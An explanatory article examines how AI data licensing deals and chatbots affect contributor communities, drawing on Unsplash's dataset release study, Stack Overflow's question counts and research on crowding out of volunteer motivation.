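# How data licensing deals change the online communities that supply AI training data

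## What is sold, who made it, and why a sale might change their behaviour

A data licensing deal is a contract in which a platform sells an AI developer the right, or the technical means, to use content that the platform's users posted. The best-known examples date from 2024. Google and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, each made a deal with Reddit, a site with more than 100,000 active discussion forums, and OpenAI made another with Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Photo libraries, art sites and the foundation behind Wikipedia have also made arrangements, on quite different terms.

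The developers need a training corpus, the body of text, images or code from which a model learns, and volunteers wrote a surprising amount of what goes into one. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Good Question!* that The Pile, a widely used corpus for language models, contains about 3.4 times as much text by weight from Stack Exchange, the network to which Stack Overflow belongs, as from Wikipedia. Contributors (anyone who posts, answers, edits, uploads or moderates) are mostly unpaid and can stop at any time. In its annual report for 2024, Reddit warned investors that a large portion of its content comes from a small number of users. If a sale leads those few users to stop contributing, the platform has less new material to sell, and later models learn from whatever the remaining contributors write.

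### The anatomy of a deal

In February 2024, Google announced in *An expanded partnership with Reddit* that it had gained access to Reddit's Data API, an interface through which software requests the site's content in bulk. Google said it would "display, train on, and otherwise use" the content. The right to display posts and the right to train on them have different consequences for the people who wrote them.

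Training means copying posts into a corpus and adjusting a model until it has learned patterns from them. The model then answers without looking anything up, and the author's name is normally lost. Display usually goes with retrieval, in which a model fetches current pages when someone asks a question and quotes or summarises them. A retrieved post can carry a link and a username, but it can also answer the question so well that the reader never visits the site.

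The API delivers posts in real time and in structured form, so the buyer does not have to parse web pages to find out who replied to whom. This may be most of what Google paid for, because by its own account it could already train on much of Reddit. Google said in the same announcement that the deal did not change its existing use of public, crawlable pages "for indexing, training, or display".

Platforms can get more than money from these deals. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2024) announced in May, Reddit can build features for users and moderators with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI becomes an advertiser on Reddit. Most detailed terms stay private, but Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, described some common ones in *Sam Altman, leader of OpenAI and one of Reddit’s largest investors* (Counts and Ghaffary, 2024). A contract can set how long a Reddit summary may appear in a Google search,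 or whether the buyer must show Reddit's branding next to an AI-generated answer. Stack Overflow promoted credit as a benefit of its deal, and in OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024) the two companies promised that ChatGPT would show attributed answers from the site. Clauses like these determine whether readers can see any trace of where a contributor's work came from.

### Why a platform can sell what its users wrote

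Reddit holds a licence to its users' posts, which every user grants by posting, but does not own them. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* (2024), a filing with California's attorney general, reproduces the user agreement that took effect in September 2024 for the United States and most other countries outside Europe. Users keep whatever ownership they have and give Reddit a licence that is worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, transferable and sublicensable. The right to sublicense makes a sale possible because it lets Reddit pass the rights on to a partner, and since the licence is royalty-free, Reddit owes the author nothing when it does. The agreement lists training AI models as an example of a permitted use, and users waive any claim to attribution.

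The licence is non-exclusive, so in principle a Redditor could sell the same comments to someone else. But one person's comments are worth very little to an AI developer, and the agreement forbids scraping the site without Reddit's written consent. Reddit therefore controls the bulk supply of its users' comments, even though it does not own them.

Stack Overflow started with a different promise. Co-founder Joel Spolsky announced in *Stack Exchange 2.0* (Joel on Software, 2010) that content on new Stack Exchange sites would belong to the public under a Creative Commons licence, "instead of being owned by individuals or businesses". The current licence, Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike (CC BY-SA), lets anyone copy, adapt and sell a work if they credit the author and share adaptations on the same terms. An AI developer that meets those conditions can therefore reuse the whole archive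 without paying.

Because Stack Overflow's posts are already available under a public licence, the company mainly sells delivery of the data, as Reddit does to Google. Its terms also contain a separate grant from users that allows the company to exploit their posts commercially, which gives it a basis for sales outside the public licence. Stack Exchange's *Acceptable Use Policy* bars automated scraping for any use that violates the network's terms or the content licence, so a contract spares the buyer a dispute over whether its scraping is allowed, as well as the engineering work of collecting the data.

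The wording of CC BY-SA is plain, but how far it binds an AI developer is less clear. The conditions of a copyright licence apply only where the user needs permission under copyright, and Creative Commons (2025), the non-profit that writes the licences, says that copyright law often permits AI training without it. It adds that choosing a stricter licence is not an effective way to keep work out of training. Where the conditions do apply, Creative Commons suggests that a link to the source of the dataset could count as attribution for training, and that a system using retrieval should ideally link to the particular work behind an answer. The ShareAlike condition would be much more demanding, because a developer that publicly shared a model based on such content would have to release it under the same licence.

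Crediting individuals whose work is used in training is also difficult in practice. Creative Commons' *Attribution and AI Outputs* (2026) notes that a single web page may hold one person's text, another's comments and a third's pictures, and the developer may know nothing about these people except the page's address. Retrieval can keep a contributor's name attached to their work, but training mostly can't.

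The Reddit and Stack Overflow licences give contributors different reasons to object to a sale. Reddit users gave the company very broad permission to use their posts, probably without reading the terms. People who answered questions on Stack Overflow let anyone use their work, provided that users credit them and share any adaptations under the same licence. They may see those two conditions as the whole bargain, so a lawful sale can still look to them like a breach.

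### Why people contribute, and how money can get in the way

Wachs and colleagues review the research on why people do this work. Only a minority of those who ask a question come back to take part once they have an answer. Those who stay have mixed reasons. Programmers learn by explaining, and a public record of good answers can impress an employer. Points and badges make their standing in the community visible. Some people enjoy helping, or feel they owe help because a stranger once helped them. Others come to see themselves as members of the community and adopt its habits, and some believe they are building a public good.

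Economists have long suspected that money can weaken motives of this kind, an effect they call crowding out. In the classic example, Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying blood donors could reduce the supply of blood. Bénabou and Tirole recount his argument in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, along with two studies by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. In one, schoolchildren collecting for charity brought in less money when they received a performance incentive. In the other, more parents picked up their children late after day-care centres began to fine them for it.

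Bénabou and Tirole, writing in 2006, offered an explanation that does not require anybody to be irrational. In their model a person chooses how much to contribute, *a*, so as to maximise the following sum (in slightly simplified notation):

(v + m·y)·a − C(a) + p·E[v | a, y] − q·E[m | a, y]

*v* is how much the person values doing good, *m* is how much they value money, *y* is the reward per unit of contribution, and C(a) is the time and effort that contribution *a* takes. The last two terms concern reputation. E[v | a, y] is other people's best guess at how public-spirited the person is, given the contribution and reward they can see, and E[m | a, y] is their guess at how greedy the person is. The weights *p* and *q* measure how much the person cares about each guess, and both grow as the act becomes more visible. The observer can also be the contributor, who wants to think well of themselves.

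A reward raises the first term and lowers the third. In an invented example, writing an answer takes 5 units of effort and brings 3 units of satisfaction and 3 of good standing, so a person writes it. If the site then offers a reward worth 1, readers begin to wonder whether the person is answering for the money, and the value of the good standing falls to 0.5. The total is now 4.5, less than the effort, so the person stops. A reward of 3 would bring the same person back. This is why Bénabou and Tirole find that total contributions can fall as rewards rise, over a wide range and possibly with a sharp drop when payment first appears. They also cite plenty of workplace evidence that incentives work, and do not claim that rewards always backfire.

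In *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier tested the reputational mechanism by experiment. They found that people do good partly to look good, and that money crowds out this motive. Payment is therefore more likely to backfire when others can see the good deed, as they can with forum posts.

A data licensing deal does not fit this theory well, though, because the buyer pays the platform and the contributor usually gets nothing (the exceptions are mostly art and photo sites). For unpaid contributors, *y* stays at zero in the model. The platform's contract gives nobody grounds to suspect them of greed, so the mechanism that Bénabou and Tirole describe gives them no direct reason to stop contributing.

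A deal can still change other parts of the same equation. The value *v* depends on what a person thinks the contribution achieves, and helping a stranger may feel different from supplying a product. Visibility may fall when readers see an answer in a chatbot without the contributor's name, which reduces the reward in reputation. Contributors may also resent seeing somebody else paid for their gift, which the model leaves out. In the blood-donor case, payment makes up for some of the lost motivation, but contributors here receive nothing to offset it. On the other hand, a deal could encourage people who mainly want to be useful, because a good answer now reaches many more readers through a chatbot than it did on the site. Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger.

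### What one anonymous upvote does

There is good experimental evidence on a related question, how a small sign of appreciation affects people who contribute without pay. Wachs and colleagues ran an experiment on Stack Overflow for 121 days between June and October 2022, ending shortly before the release of ChatGPT. A script picked new questions at random and gave each of them one or two anonymous upvotes, while other questions served as controls. The askers did not know they were in a study. Each upvote added 10 reputation points, a substantial gain for the median user, who had 15.

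The final sample had 22,856 users. Within four weeks, 27.1% of the control group had asked another question, compared with 28.8% of those who received upvotes, a relative increase of 6.3%. The share who answered somebody else's question was 16.3% in the control group and 18.4% among those who received upvotes, a relative increase of 12.9%. After twelve weeks, the effect on asking had faded, but there was still a 6.4% effect on answering. The study found no added benefit from a second upvote, but was too small to rule out a modest one.

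These pooled figures are less certain than Wachs and colleagues suggest when they call the effects robust. About a third of the intended sample dropped out, mostly because users deleted their questions, and the control group lost more than the group that received two upvotes. The researchers calculated worst-case bounds to show how far these uneven losses could have distorted the result. In their appendix, the pooled bounds run from −1.3 to +2.8 percentage points for asking and from −1.2 to +2.9 for answering, so both ranges include zero. The comparison between a single upvote and none is more reliable because its bounds stay above zero, at 1.2 to 3.0 points for asking and 0.9 to 2.8 for answering.

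An upvote also moves a question up the rankings, where more people see it and someone is more likely to answer. Wachs and colleagues estimate that this chain of events explains at most about a fifth of the upvote's effect on later asking, but perhaps as much as two-thirds of its effect on later answering. Getting help from a person seems to lead some askers to help others. Extra views without an answer had no such association with later activity.

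The experiment shows why a community can shrink even if no contributor objects to AI, though it did not involve a licensing deal. Someone who reads a Stack Overflow answer through a chatbot does not vote or reply, and each missing vote or reply makes another user slightly less likely to stay.

### Three causes that arrive together

If contributions fall after a deal, the deal may have had little to do with it, because at least three things have been happening to these sites at once.

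A licensing response is a change in what contributors do because their work is being supplied for AI training. Contributors must know about the supply and either dislike or like it. The response should therefore begin when the news becomes public and be strongest among people whose own work is in the licensed data. Some behaviour is hard to explain any other way, such as deleting old answers that take no effort to leave up, or contributing as before but on a rival site.

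Chatbot substitution means people ask a chatbot, or read an AI search summary, instead of visiting the community or posting there. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, well over a year before the Reddit and Stack Overflow deals, so a decline already under way in early 2023 cannot be a reaction to those deals. Substitution should reduce questions and visits first, with the largest drops in subjects that chatbots handle well. It should also affect sites that never sold their data.

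A platform may also restrict access by closing free routes to its content in order to stop scraping. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noticed that from about June 25, 2024, Reddit's robots.txt, the file that lists which pages automated crawlers may visit, disallowed all crawlers. Google's search engine still worked on the site, and Willison thought Google's licensing deal with Reddit was the likely reason, though nobody had confirmed this. A restriction hurts the people who used the closed route, such as readers arriving from other search engines or moderators whose tools depended on an API. If activity drops only among these people, starting on the day the route closed, the restriction is a more likely cause than their feelings about AI.

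In practice the three affect one another. A platform has more reason to restrict access to its content once it has a paying customer for it. The content it sells also improves the chatbots that draw its visitors away, and Reddit's annual report lists language models among its competitors, some of which may have been trained on Reddit posts. So the full effect of a deal may be much larger than the licensing response, which is only the part caused by contributors' reaction to the use of their work.

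### Subtracting one change from another

Researchers usually isolate the effect of one cause by comparing people it affected with similar people it didn't. When events happen to create two such groups, the situation is called a natural experiment. Unsplash, a site for free stock photographs, created one in August 2020 when it released a dataset covering 25,000 of its pictures for uses that included commercial AI training. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) compared photographers who had pictures in the dataset with photographers who did not.

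Their comparison uses a method called difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form needs only four numbers. The numbers below are invented averages of monthly uploads per photographer.

| | Before the release | After the release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures in the dataset | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| No pictures in the dataset | 8 | 7 | −1 |

Uploads by photographers in the dataset fell by 4 after the release (first row). Uploads by the other photographers also fell, by 1, for reasons unrelated to having pictures in the dataset, perhaps the season or a new rival site. Subtracting this change from the first gives an estimated effect of (6 − 10) − (7 − 8) = −3. Comparing the two groups only after the release would have given a difference of 1, because the photographers in the dataset uploaded more to begin with.

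This comparison assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the release. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel during the months before. If they did not, that is a reason to doubt the estimate. Every photographer, including those in the comparison group, was also affected a little, because Unsplash offered a second dataset covering its entire collection to non-commercial researchers who applied for it. The estimate therefore measures only the extra effect of the more open release. If the comparison group reacted too, the true response was larger than the estimate.

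The other two causes are easier to rule out here. ChatGPT did not exist in August 2020, and the release opened access to pictures instead of closing it. The later deals are much harder to study in this way. Reddit and Stack Overflow sold access to their whole public archives, so hardly anyone on either site was outside the deal. A comparison group has to come from another site, and by 2024 chatbots were affecting every other site too, seldom to the same degree.

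## Unsplash: what photographers did when their pictures were released for AI training

When Unsplash released its dataset in August 2020, its licence already let anyone download, copy, modify and distribute every picture on the site for free, including for commercial purposes, without asking or crediting the photographer. The licence was irrevocable. It did not allow anyone to compile the pictures "to replicate a similar or competing service", but it did not mention AI. A company training a model on a few thousand Unsplash photographs could reasonably have argued that it already had permission.

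The release packaged some of those pictures into two datasets. The Lite dataset, which is open to commercial use, has about 25,000 nature photographs, along with keywords and records of a million searches. The Full dataset, reserved for non-commercial research, held just over 2 million pictures at launch and has since grown to more than 5.4 million. The title of PetaPixel's *Unsplash Releases 2 Million Images as Massive Open-Source Dataset* (2020) suggests that the photography press was more interested in the larger dataset.

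So the ordinary licence had already given away most of what photographers gave up when their pictures were included in the Lite dataset. The dataset made it easier for AI developers to get the pictures, and photographers were more likely to hear that this might happen. The reaction was surprisingly large for what looks like a small change.

### Who was in the dataset

Peukert and colleagues have revised their April 2024 draft and retitled the latest version *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*. Its comparison of photographers with and without pictures in the Lite dataset depends on how those pictures were selected.

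Unsplash chose the pictures itself, taking curated ones on a single theme. This makes the comparison between photographers much more reliable. If Unsplash had asked for volunteers, the photographers in the dataset would have been the ones who minded AI least, and any later difference between the groups might have reflected that attitude. Under Unsplash's method, someone with a well-regarded photograph of a lake could end up in the dataset while an equally good photographer of offices stayed out, whatever either of them thought about AI.

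The choice was not random, though. Curation favours good photographers, and a nature theme favours people who spend time outdoors. The estimate can still be sound if the two groups were on parallel paths. Encouragingly, *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, an account from Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works, reports that the two groups behaved similarly before the release.

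Although the groups behaved similarly beforehand, a separate shock could have hit nature photographers in particular at about the same time. The pandemic is an obvious candidate, since travel restrictions affect people who photograph mountains more than people who photograph coffee cups. But many of the photographers also post on Instagram, and Peukert and colleagues found no significant change in their activity there. People who were taking fewer pictures would probably have posted less on both sites.

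Photographers may get picked for a curated collection when they are most enthusiastic about the site, then lose interest over the following years. The Instagram check is less useful against this explanation, because a loss of interest in Unsplash would reduce uploads there without affecting Instagram, just as a reaction to the dataset would. The similar trends before the release count against this explanation but can't rule it out, because the decline in interest may not have begun until after the release.

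### More departures and fewer uploads

Photographers whose pictures were in the dataset left Unsplash at a higher rate than the comparison group. Those who stayed uploaded about 40% fewer new pictures a month than they otherwise would have. Photographers with several pictures in the dataset reacted more strongly than those with one, and professionals and more successful photographers reacted more strongly than the rest.

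It makes sense that the reaction appeared in new uploads. Photographers who objected to the release could do little about the pictures already in it, because the licence was irrevocable and anyone might already have a copy. One of the few things they could still do was withhold new pictures, which would also keep those pictures out of future datasets. Unsplash says on its dataset page that it will add new images to later versions as its library grows.

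Photographers with several pictures in the dataset reacted more strongly than those with fewer, which supports this reading. The evidence is not conclusive, because having many pictures chosen also suggests that a photographer is prolific and successful, and successful photographers reacted more anyway.

A 40% fall also implies something about how many photographers knew. Suppose that only those who had heard about the dataset changed their behaviour. Nobody can upload fewer than zero pictures, so even if everyone who knew had stopped completely, they must have accounted for at least 40% of the uploads that the group would otherwise have made. If they merely cut their uploads by half, they must have accounted for 80%:

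share who knew × reduction among those who knew = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

For this explanation to hold, many photographers must have known about a dataset of nature pictures released two years before most people had seen an image generator. They could have known, because the photography press covered the release and anyone could download the Lite dataset and look for their own work in it. But as Esade acknowledges, the researchers did not ask the photographers why they left or uploaded less. A survey would have shown whether they knew about the release. Without one, the case that they were responding to the licensing depends on how well their behaviour fits that explanation and on the lack of a better one.

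Esade also treats the Instagram result as evidence that photographers did not move their work to another platform. This evidence is weak because people use Instagram to show pictures to followers, and a photographer who no longer wanted to give pictures to Unsplash would more naturally turn to a paid stock agency or another free library. Some of the missing uploads may have gone there. Unsplash loses the pictures either way, but for AI developers as a whole it matters whether the pictures became unavailable or moved to a site that charges for them.

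### Why professionals reacted most

Professionals reacted more than amateurs. If the release had mainly spoiled the pleasure of giving, amateurs should have reacted at least as much, because pleasure is most of what they get from the site. A professional may post free pictures on Unsplash partly to advertise paid work, and a model trained on those pictures could eventually compete for that work. An amateur with no clients has very little to lose from the release. In the terms of Bénabou and Tirole's model, the professionals' response looks more like a change in what a contribution costs them than a change in how much they value doing good.

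Another possible explanation is that professionals follow news about their industry and were more likely to hear about the dataset. That would produce the same pattern even if amateurs minded just as much once they knew. If professionals had more at stake, hobbyist communities should react mildly to later licensing deals, but if professionals were only better informed, hobbyists could react strongly to a widely reported deal like Reddit's.

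Esade reports that the fall in uploads grew larger after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion and similar image generators became widely available. The dataset had not changed, but photographers could now see what a company might build with pictures like theirs, and far more people were talking about it. This timing fits both explanations, because the stakes and awareness rose together.

The later period is also harder to interpret than the first two years. Image generators can replace stock photographs, so from August 2022 onwards some photographers may have given up on stock photography whether or not their work was in the dataset. This would not affect the comparison if both groups were equally exposed to competition from generators. But the photographers in the dataset came from a curated collection, and if more of them sold pictures for a living, that competition would have discouraged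 them more. Part of the widening gap could then be due to image generators replacing stock photographs, rather than to the dataset's release.

An average over the whole period can also hide how the reaction changed over time. Suppose, as an invented example, that uploads fell by 30% in the 24 months before August 2022 and by 60% in the 12 months after it. The three-year average would be (24 × 30 + 12 × 60) / 36 = 40%. The 60% figure would be more relevant than the average to the deals of 2024, because contributors in 2024 knew what generative AI was. The 30% figure would be the cleanest evidence that the release itself caused the reaction.

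### A paid service that keeps pictures out of training

Unsplash later gave photographers another option, Unsplash+, a subscription service that pays contributors and bars the use of their pictures for machine learning. Subscribers get a perpetual, royalty-free licence. Spratt explains in *What is the Unsplash+ License?* that they also get a legal guarantee covering property, privacy and publicity rights in whatever the picture shows.

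According to Esade, photographers whose work was in the AI dataset were three times as likely as others to join Unsplash+. Esade takes this as a sign that creators were acting strategically as they came to understand what their work was worth to AI. That may be right, but Unsplash+ both pays photographers and bans the use of their work for machine learning, so some may have joined mainly for the ban, while others may have wanted to be paid all along. Photographers good enough for a curated collection are also the most likely to do well in a paid one, so some of the difference might have appeared without any dataset.

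Still, the result shows that many of these photographers were willing to supply pictures to Unsplash on other terms. It also makes the fall in free uploads harder to interpret, because a picture that goes to Unsplash+ is lost to the free collection and to AI training but is still available to designers who pay.

Unsplash has also restricted the use of its free pictures for machine learning or AI, according to Santos's help-centre page *What do you mean by “compiling images to replicate a similar or competing service”?*, which directs readers to the page about the datasets. Developers could have relied on the ordinary licence in 2020, but they are now supposed to go through Unsplash. The Lite dataset remains available for commercial use, so photographers whose pictures are already in it gain little from the stricter rule.

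### Less variety and more repetition

The thousandth photograph of a sunset adds less to a training corpus than the first photograph of an unfamiliar plant, but a count of uploads doesn't measure this difference. Peukert and colleagues therefore also estimated changes in the new pictures' variety (how much they differ from one another) and novelty (how little they repeat existing pictures).

These are the figures that changed most between versions:

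| | Draft of April 2024 | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | down about 4% | down about 5% |
| Novelty | repetition up about 2.5% | down about 30% |

The estimate for variety barely changed between the two versions, but the estimate for novelty became roughly twelve times as large, which is too big a jump to come from a few more months of data. The two versions probably use different scales for novelty, and a 2.5% rise in repetition is not necessarily a 2.5% fall in novelty. Esade's account still gives the draft's numbers, although it appeared in 2026. The direction is the same in both versions, but the 30% estimate for novelty is less reliable than the fall in uploads because it depends much more on how novelty is measured.

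Peukert and colleagues attribute both declines mainly to which photographers left the site. The collection could become more repetitive even if those who stayed kept taking the same kinds of pictures. Suppose, for example, that professionals upload 40 pictures a month, 20 of them on subjects that are rare on the site, while amateurs upload 60, of which 6 are on rare subjects. If half the professionals leave, and professional uploads halve with the same mix of subjects, the share of new pictures on rare subjects falls from 26% to 20%.

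| | All pictures | On rare subjects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 + 60 = 100 | 20 + 6 = 26 | 26% |
| After | 20 + 60 = 80 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 20% |

The total falls by a fifth, but the number of pictures on rare subjects falls by well over a third. Nobody in the example has changed what they photograph. The loss comes entirely from the people with unusual pictures leaving.

When a platform loses good pictures because photographers leave, it has to win those photographers back or find others like them. If they had stayed but kept back their best work, small rewards or a promise of credit might have persuaded them to share it. A platform that tracks only its upload count may also fail to notice the loss, especially if new amateurs arrive quickly enough to keep the total steady.

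### What if Unsplash had released everything?

The Lite dataset contained a tiny part of the collection, so even a strong reaction from the photographers in it did limited damage to the site. Peukert and colleagues estimate that releasing the whole collection in the same way would have cut new uploads by about half.

Some simple arithmetic, separate from their own calculation, shows roughly what this requires. If everyone who stays uploads 40% less, 60% of the old flow remains. To bring that down to 50%, photographers responsible for another sixth of the uploads have to leave:

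(1 − 0.4) × (1 − 1/6) = 0.5

The estimate is plausible if photographers across the catalogue would behave like those in the Lite dataset. They may not, because professionals and successful photographers reacted most in the study, and the Lite dataset, being curated, probably contains a larger share of them than the catalogue does. Suppose these photographers supply a fifth of all uploads and would cut them by half, while everyone else would cut theirs by 20%. Total uploads would then fall by 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 26%, about half the estimated loss. These figures are invented, but they show how much the total loss depends on photographers whom the Lite dataset mostly left out.

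The estimate could also be too low, because the measured 40% excludes any reaction the comparison group had to the Full dataset. On the other hand, a photographer might resent being singled out for a dataset more than being included with everyone else. And if half the supply disappeared, the remaining photographers would have less competition for downloads, so some might upload more. The study can't measure any of these effects, because a full release never happened.

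The result needs even more care when applied to the data licensing deals of 2024, because Unsplash gave the Lite dataset away. Its photographers could object to the use of their work, but not to someone else being paid for it. The study is good evidence that people may react when their work is supplied for AI training, even without payment. A paid deal adds a second grievance, which could strengthen the reaction, but the deal could also weaken it if the platform shares the money or spends it on something contributors want.

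The contributors also differ. Most people who answer programming questions don't sell answers, so a model trained on their work doesn't take their customers. Joshua Gans's model in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (2024) implies that AI trained on people's work can even give those who contribute to create a public good more reason to supply the contributions that take most effort. The photographers who reacted most on Unsplash had professional work to protect. A 40% fall on a site where few contributors do would need another explanation, and an obvious one existed by 2023.

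## Stack Overflow: why the questions stopped

Programmers asked 1,336,266 questions on Stack Overflow in 2022 and 788,512 in 2023. This 41% fall was about as large as the drop in uploads among the Unsplash photographers, but it happened before Stack Overflow announced its deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024. By September 2026, the site was getting fewer than a thousand questions a month.

### Counting the questions

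Anyone can count the questions with the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the network's database. PPC Land, a marketing news site, went through the whole monthly series in August 2026. Some of the yearly totals:

| Year | New questions | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (the highest) | 2,183,926 | |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
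| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 | |

The busiest month was March 2014, with 207,204 questions. July 2026 had 1,442, or 0.7% as many. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives newer figures from the same tool: 1,019 in August, 969 in September and 808 in the first 24 days of October, a pace of about 1,040 for the full month. The decline has roughly levelled off since the spring, though the count was already too low to fall much further.

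Published counts for the same month often disagree, mainly because the Data Explorer leaves out questions that users or moderators have deleted. Older months have had more time to lose questions, so PPC Land reasons that the true fall since 2014 is probably steeper than 99.3%. But new questions are deleted quickly too. In the 2022 upvote experiment, Wachs and colleagues lost about 21% of their sample to deletion before the follow-up. The count for a month that has just ended therefore falls over the next few weeks. PPC Land's 1,442 for July 2026 came from a query in the first days of August, and a week later Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) put the same month at 1,304.

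Counts taken partway through a month can badly understate the month's total. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) reported on January 5 that volume had fallen to about 300 questions a month, but that count covered only the first few days of January. Users asked 2,910 questions over the full month.

Deletion can't explain every difference, because some counts are higher in the later snapshot. PPC Land has 3,314 questions for December 2025 and 1,076 for June 2026, while Cornelißen's later snapshot has 4,166 and 1,705. Moderators may have restored some questions, or the database may now classify some posts differently. Either way, the discrepancy is several hundred questions a month, which is small compared with the fall of more than 200,000 in the monthly count.

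These numbers don't measure how many people read the site. In *Insights into Stack Overflow's traffic*, a 2023 statement, Stack Overflow said that year's traffic was only about 5% below 2022's, and blamed a dip of about 14% in April on developers trying out GPT-4. A contributor with 64,000 reputation points replied that he used to be busy answering questions in his spare time and now had next to nothing to do. Both could be right, because people can go on reading the archive's roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers for years after they stop adding to it. The company was still making a similar point in October 2026, when its head of community, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), described the decline as "a change in how people access knowledge". But the difference between reading and asking matters to a company that sells data, because the archive needs new questions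 to stay current, even if readers still find the old answers useful.

### Six months with ChatGPT

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, serve programmers in countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. The other two, Mathematics and MathOverflow, cover university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly at the time. The data run from January 2022 to May 2023, covering 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and 25 after.

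The study uses the difference-in-differences method in this form:

log(posts) = site + week + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after the release, otherwise 0)

The site term accounts for Stack Overflow being far larger than the other sites, and the week term accounts for holidays and anything else that affected all five sites at once. β measures the extra change on Stack Overflow. The estimate is −0.163, and e^−0.163 is about 0.85, so Stack Overflow had 15% fewer posts than expected from the comparison with the other sites. This is an average over six months in which people were still discovering ChatGPT. By the end of April 2023, the gap had grown to about 25%.

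The often-quoted 25% fall is in posts, which here means questions and answers together. Questions alone fell by about 10% on average, and the evidence for that fall is marginal (it misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance). Answers must therefore have fallen by more than questions did.

Stack Overflow may already have been shrinking before ChatGPT, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues allowed each site its own trend, and the result held. It also held when they excluded the Russian and Chinese sites, some of whose users could reach ChatGPT through a VPN. They call 25% a lower bound because such use would make the estimate too small.

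Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, compared the number of questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics in the months around ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. By late March 2023, questions were down by more than 10% per topic, they reported in Communications of the ACM. They also estimated how many people would have visited the site without ChatGPT, using a weighted mix of other popular websites whose traffic had tracked Stack Overflow's until the release. Actual visits were about 12% below that estimate, a difference of roughly a million people a day.

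A third team's results show how much the estimated decline depends on method. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023) put the average fall in questions at 2.6% in their conference paper, *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer*. Their journal article, *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, puts it at 14.09%, rising to 27.88% by May 2023. All three teams found a decline, and two estimated it at roughly a quarter by the spring, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

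The differences between topics are at least as persuasive as the averages. If people were taking their questions to a chatbot, the biggest losses should be in subjects the chatbot could answer well, and they were. Burtch and colleagues found large falls for Python and its libraries, and little change for Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and other tools where a good answer depends on a company's private set-up. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that languages with more public code on GitHub, which was part of ChatGPT's training data, tended to lose more posts (a correlation of −0.45).

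### Why Reddit's programmers kept posting

Burtch and colleagues ran the same analysis on Reddit forums covering the same technologies and found no detectable fall. A general slump in programming or in programmers' free time is therefore unlikely to explain the decline on Stack Overflow, since either should have shown up on Reddit too.

They attribute the difference to what they call social fabric. People on Reddit's developer forums have ties to one another, whereas Stack Overflow is built almost entirely for exchanging information. A chatbot can answer programming questions, but it is a poor substitute for a group of people you know.

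A simpler explanation, the difference in subject matter, would produce the same result. People go to Reddit to argue about which framework is worth learning or to complain about a job interview, and in early 2023 ChatGPT was not a great replacement for that, even for someone with no friends on the forum. Stack Overflow wants practical questions with answers that others can check, which are the kind a chatbot handles best. The study can't separate the two explanations, and they lead to different advice. Stack Overflow could try to build social ties if those are what protect a community, but it would have to become a different sort of site if the protection comes from the subject matter.

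### Who left

Quinn and Gutt (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking*, grouped Stack Exchange users by how often they had asked questions before ChatGPT. Their difference-in-differences estimate is that casual users posted about 18.2% fewer questions afterwards. More frequent askers cut back less, according to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where both researchers work. The casual users' remaining questions also became more complex and more novel, while the other groups' changed little. Quinn and Gutt think casual users now take their easy questions to ChatGPT and bring the rest to the forum, whereas committed users may value the community for its own sake.

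Researchers disagree about whether newcomers were the ones who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of askers' accounts rose after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that newer users were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that first-ever posts fell by about 8% relative to the comparison sites, against about 22% for people with between 1 and 100 earlier posts and 15% for those with more than 100. Part of the disagreement comes from defining newcomers by account age in one study and by number of earlier posts in the other, since someone can open an account and read for years before posting.

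But the second set of numbers also suggests that people still turned up once and then didn't come back. A later study of seven Stack Exchange communities, by Junlei Du and colleagues, found something similar over a longer period. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) reports that in the communities whose questions AI handles best, people who joined after ChatGPT's release were only about half as likely as earlier newcomers to be taking part a year later, while the core of regulars barely changed. A site can keep going like this for a while, until its regulars start to leave and there are too few newcomers to replace them.

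It is less clear whether experts are leaving. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'* describes Ching's explanation, "signal compression": once anyone can use AI to produce an answer that looks expert, readers can tell less about the writer from a good answer. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, this would reduce the reputational reward for answering, and experts have the most reputation to protect.

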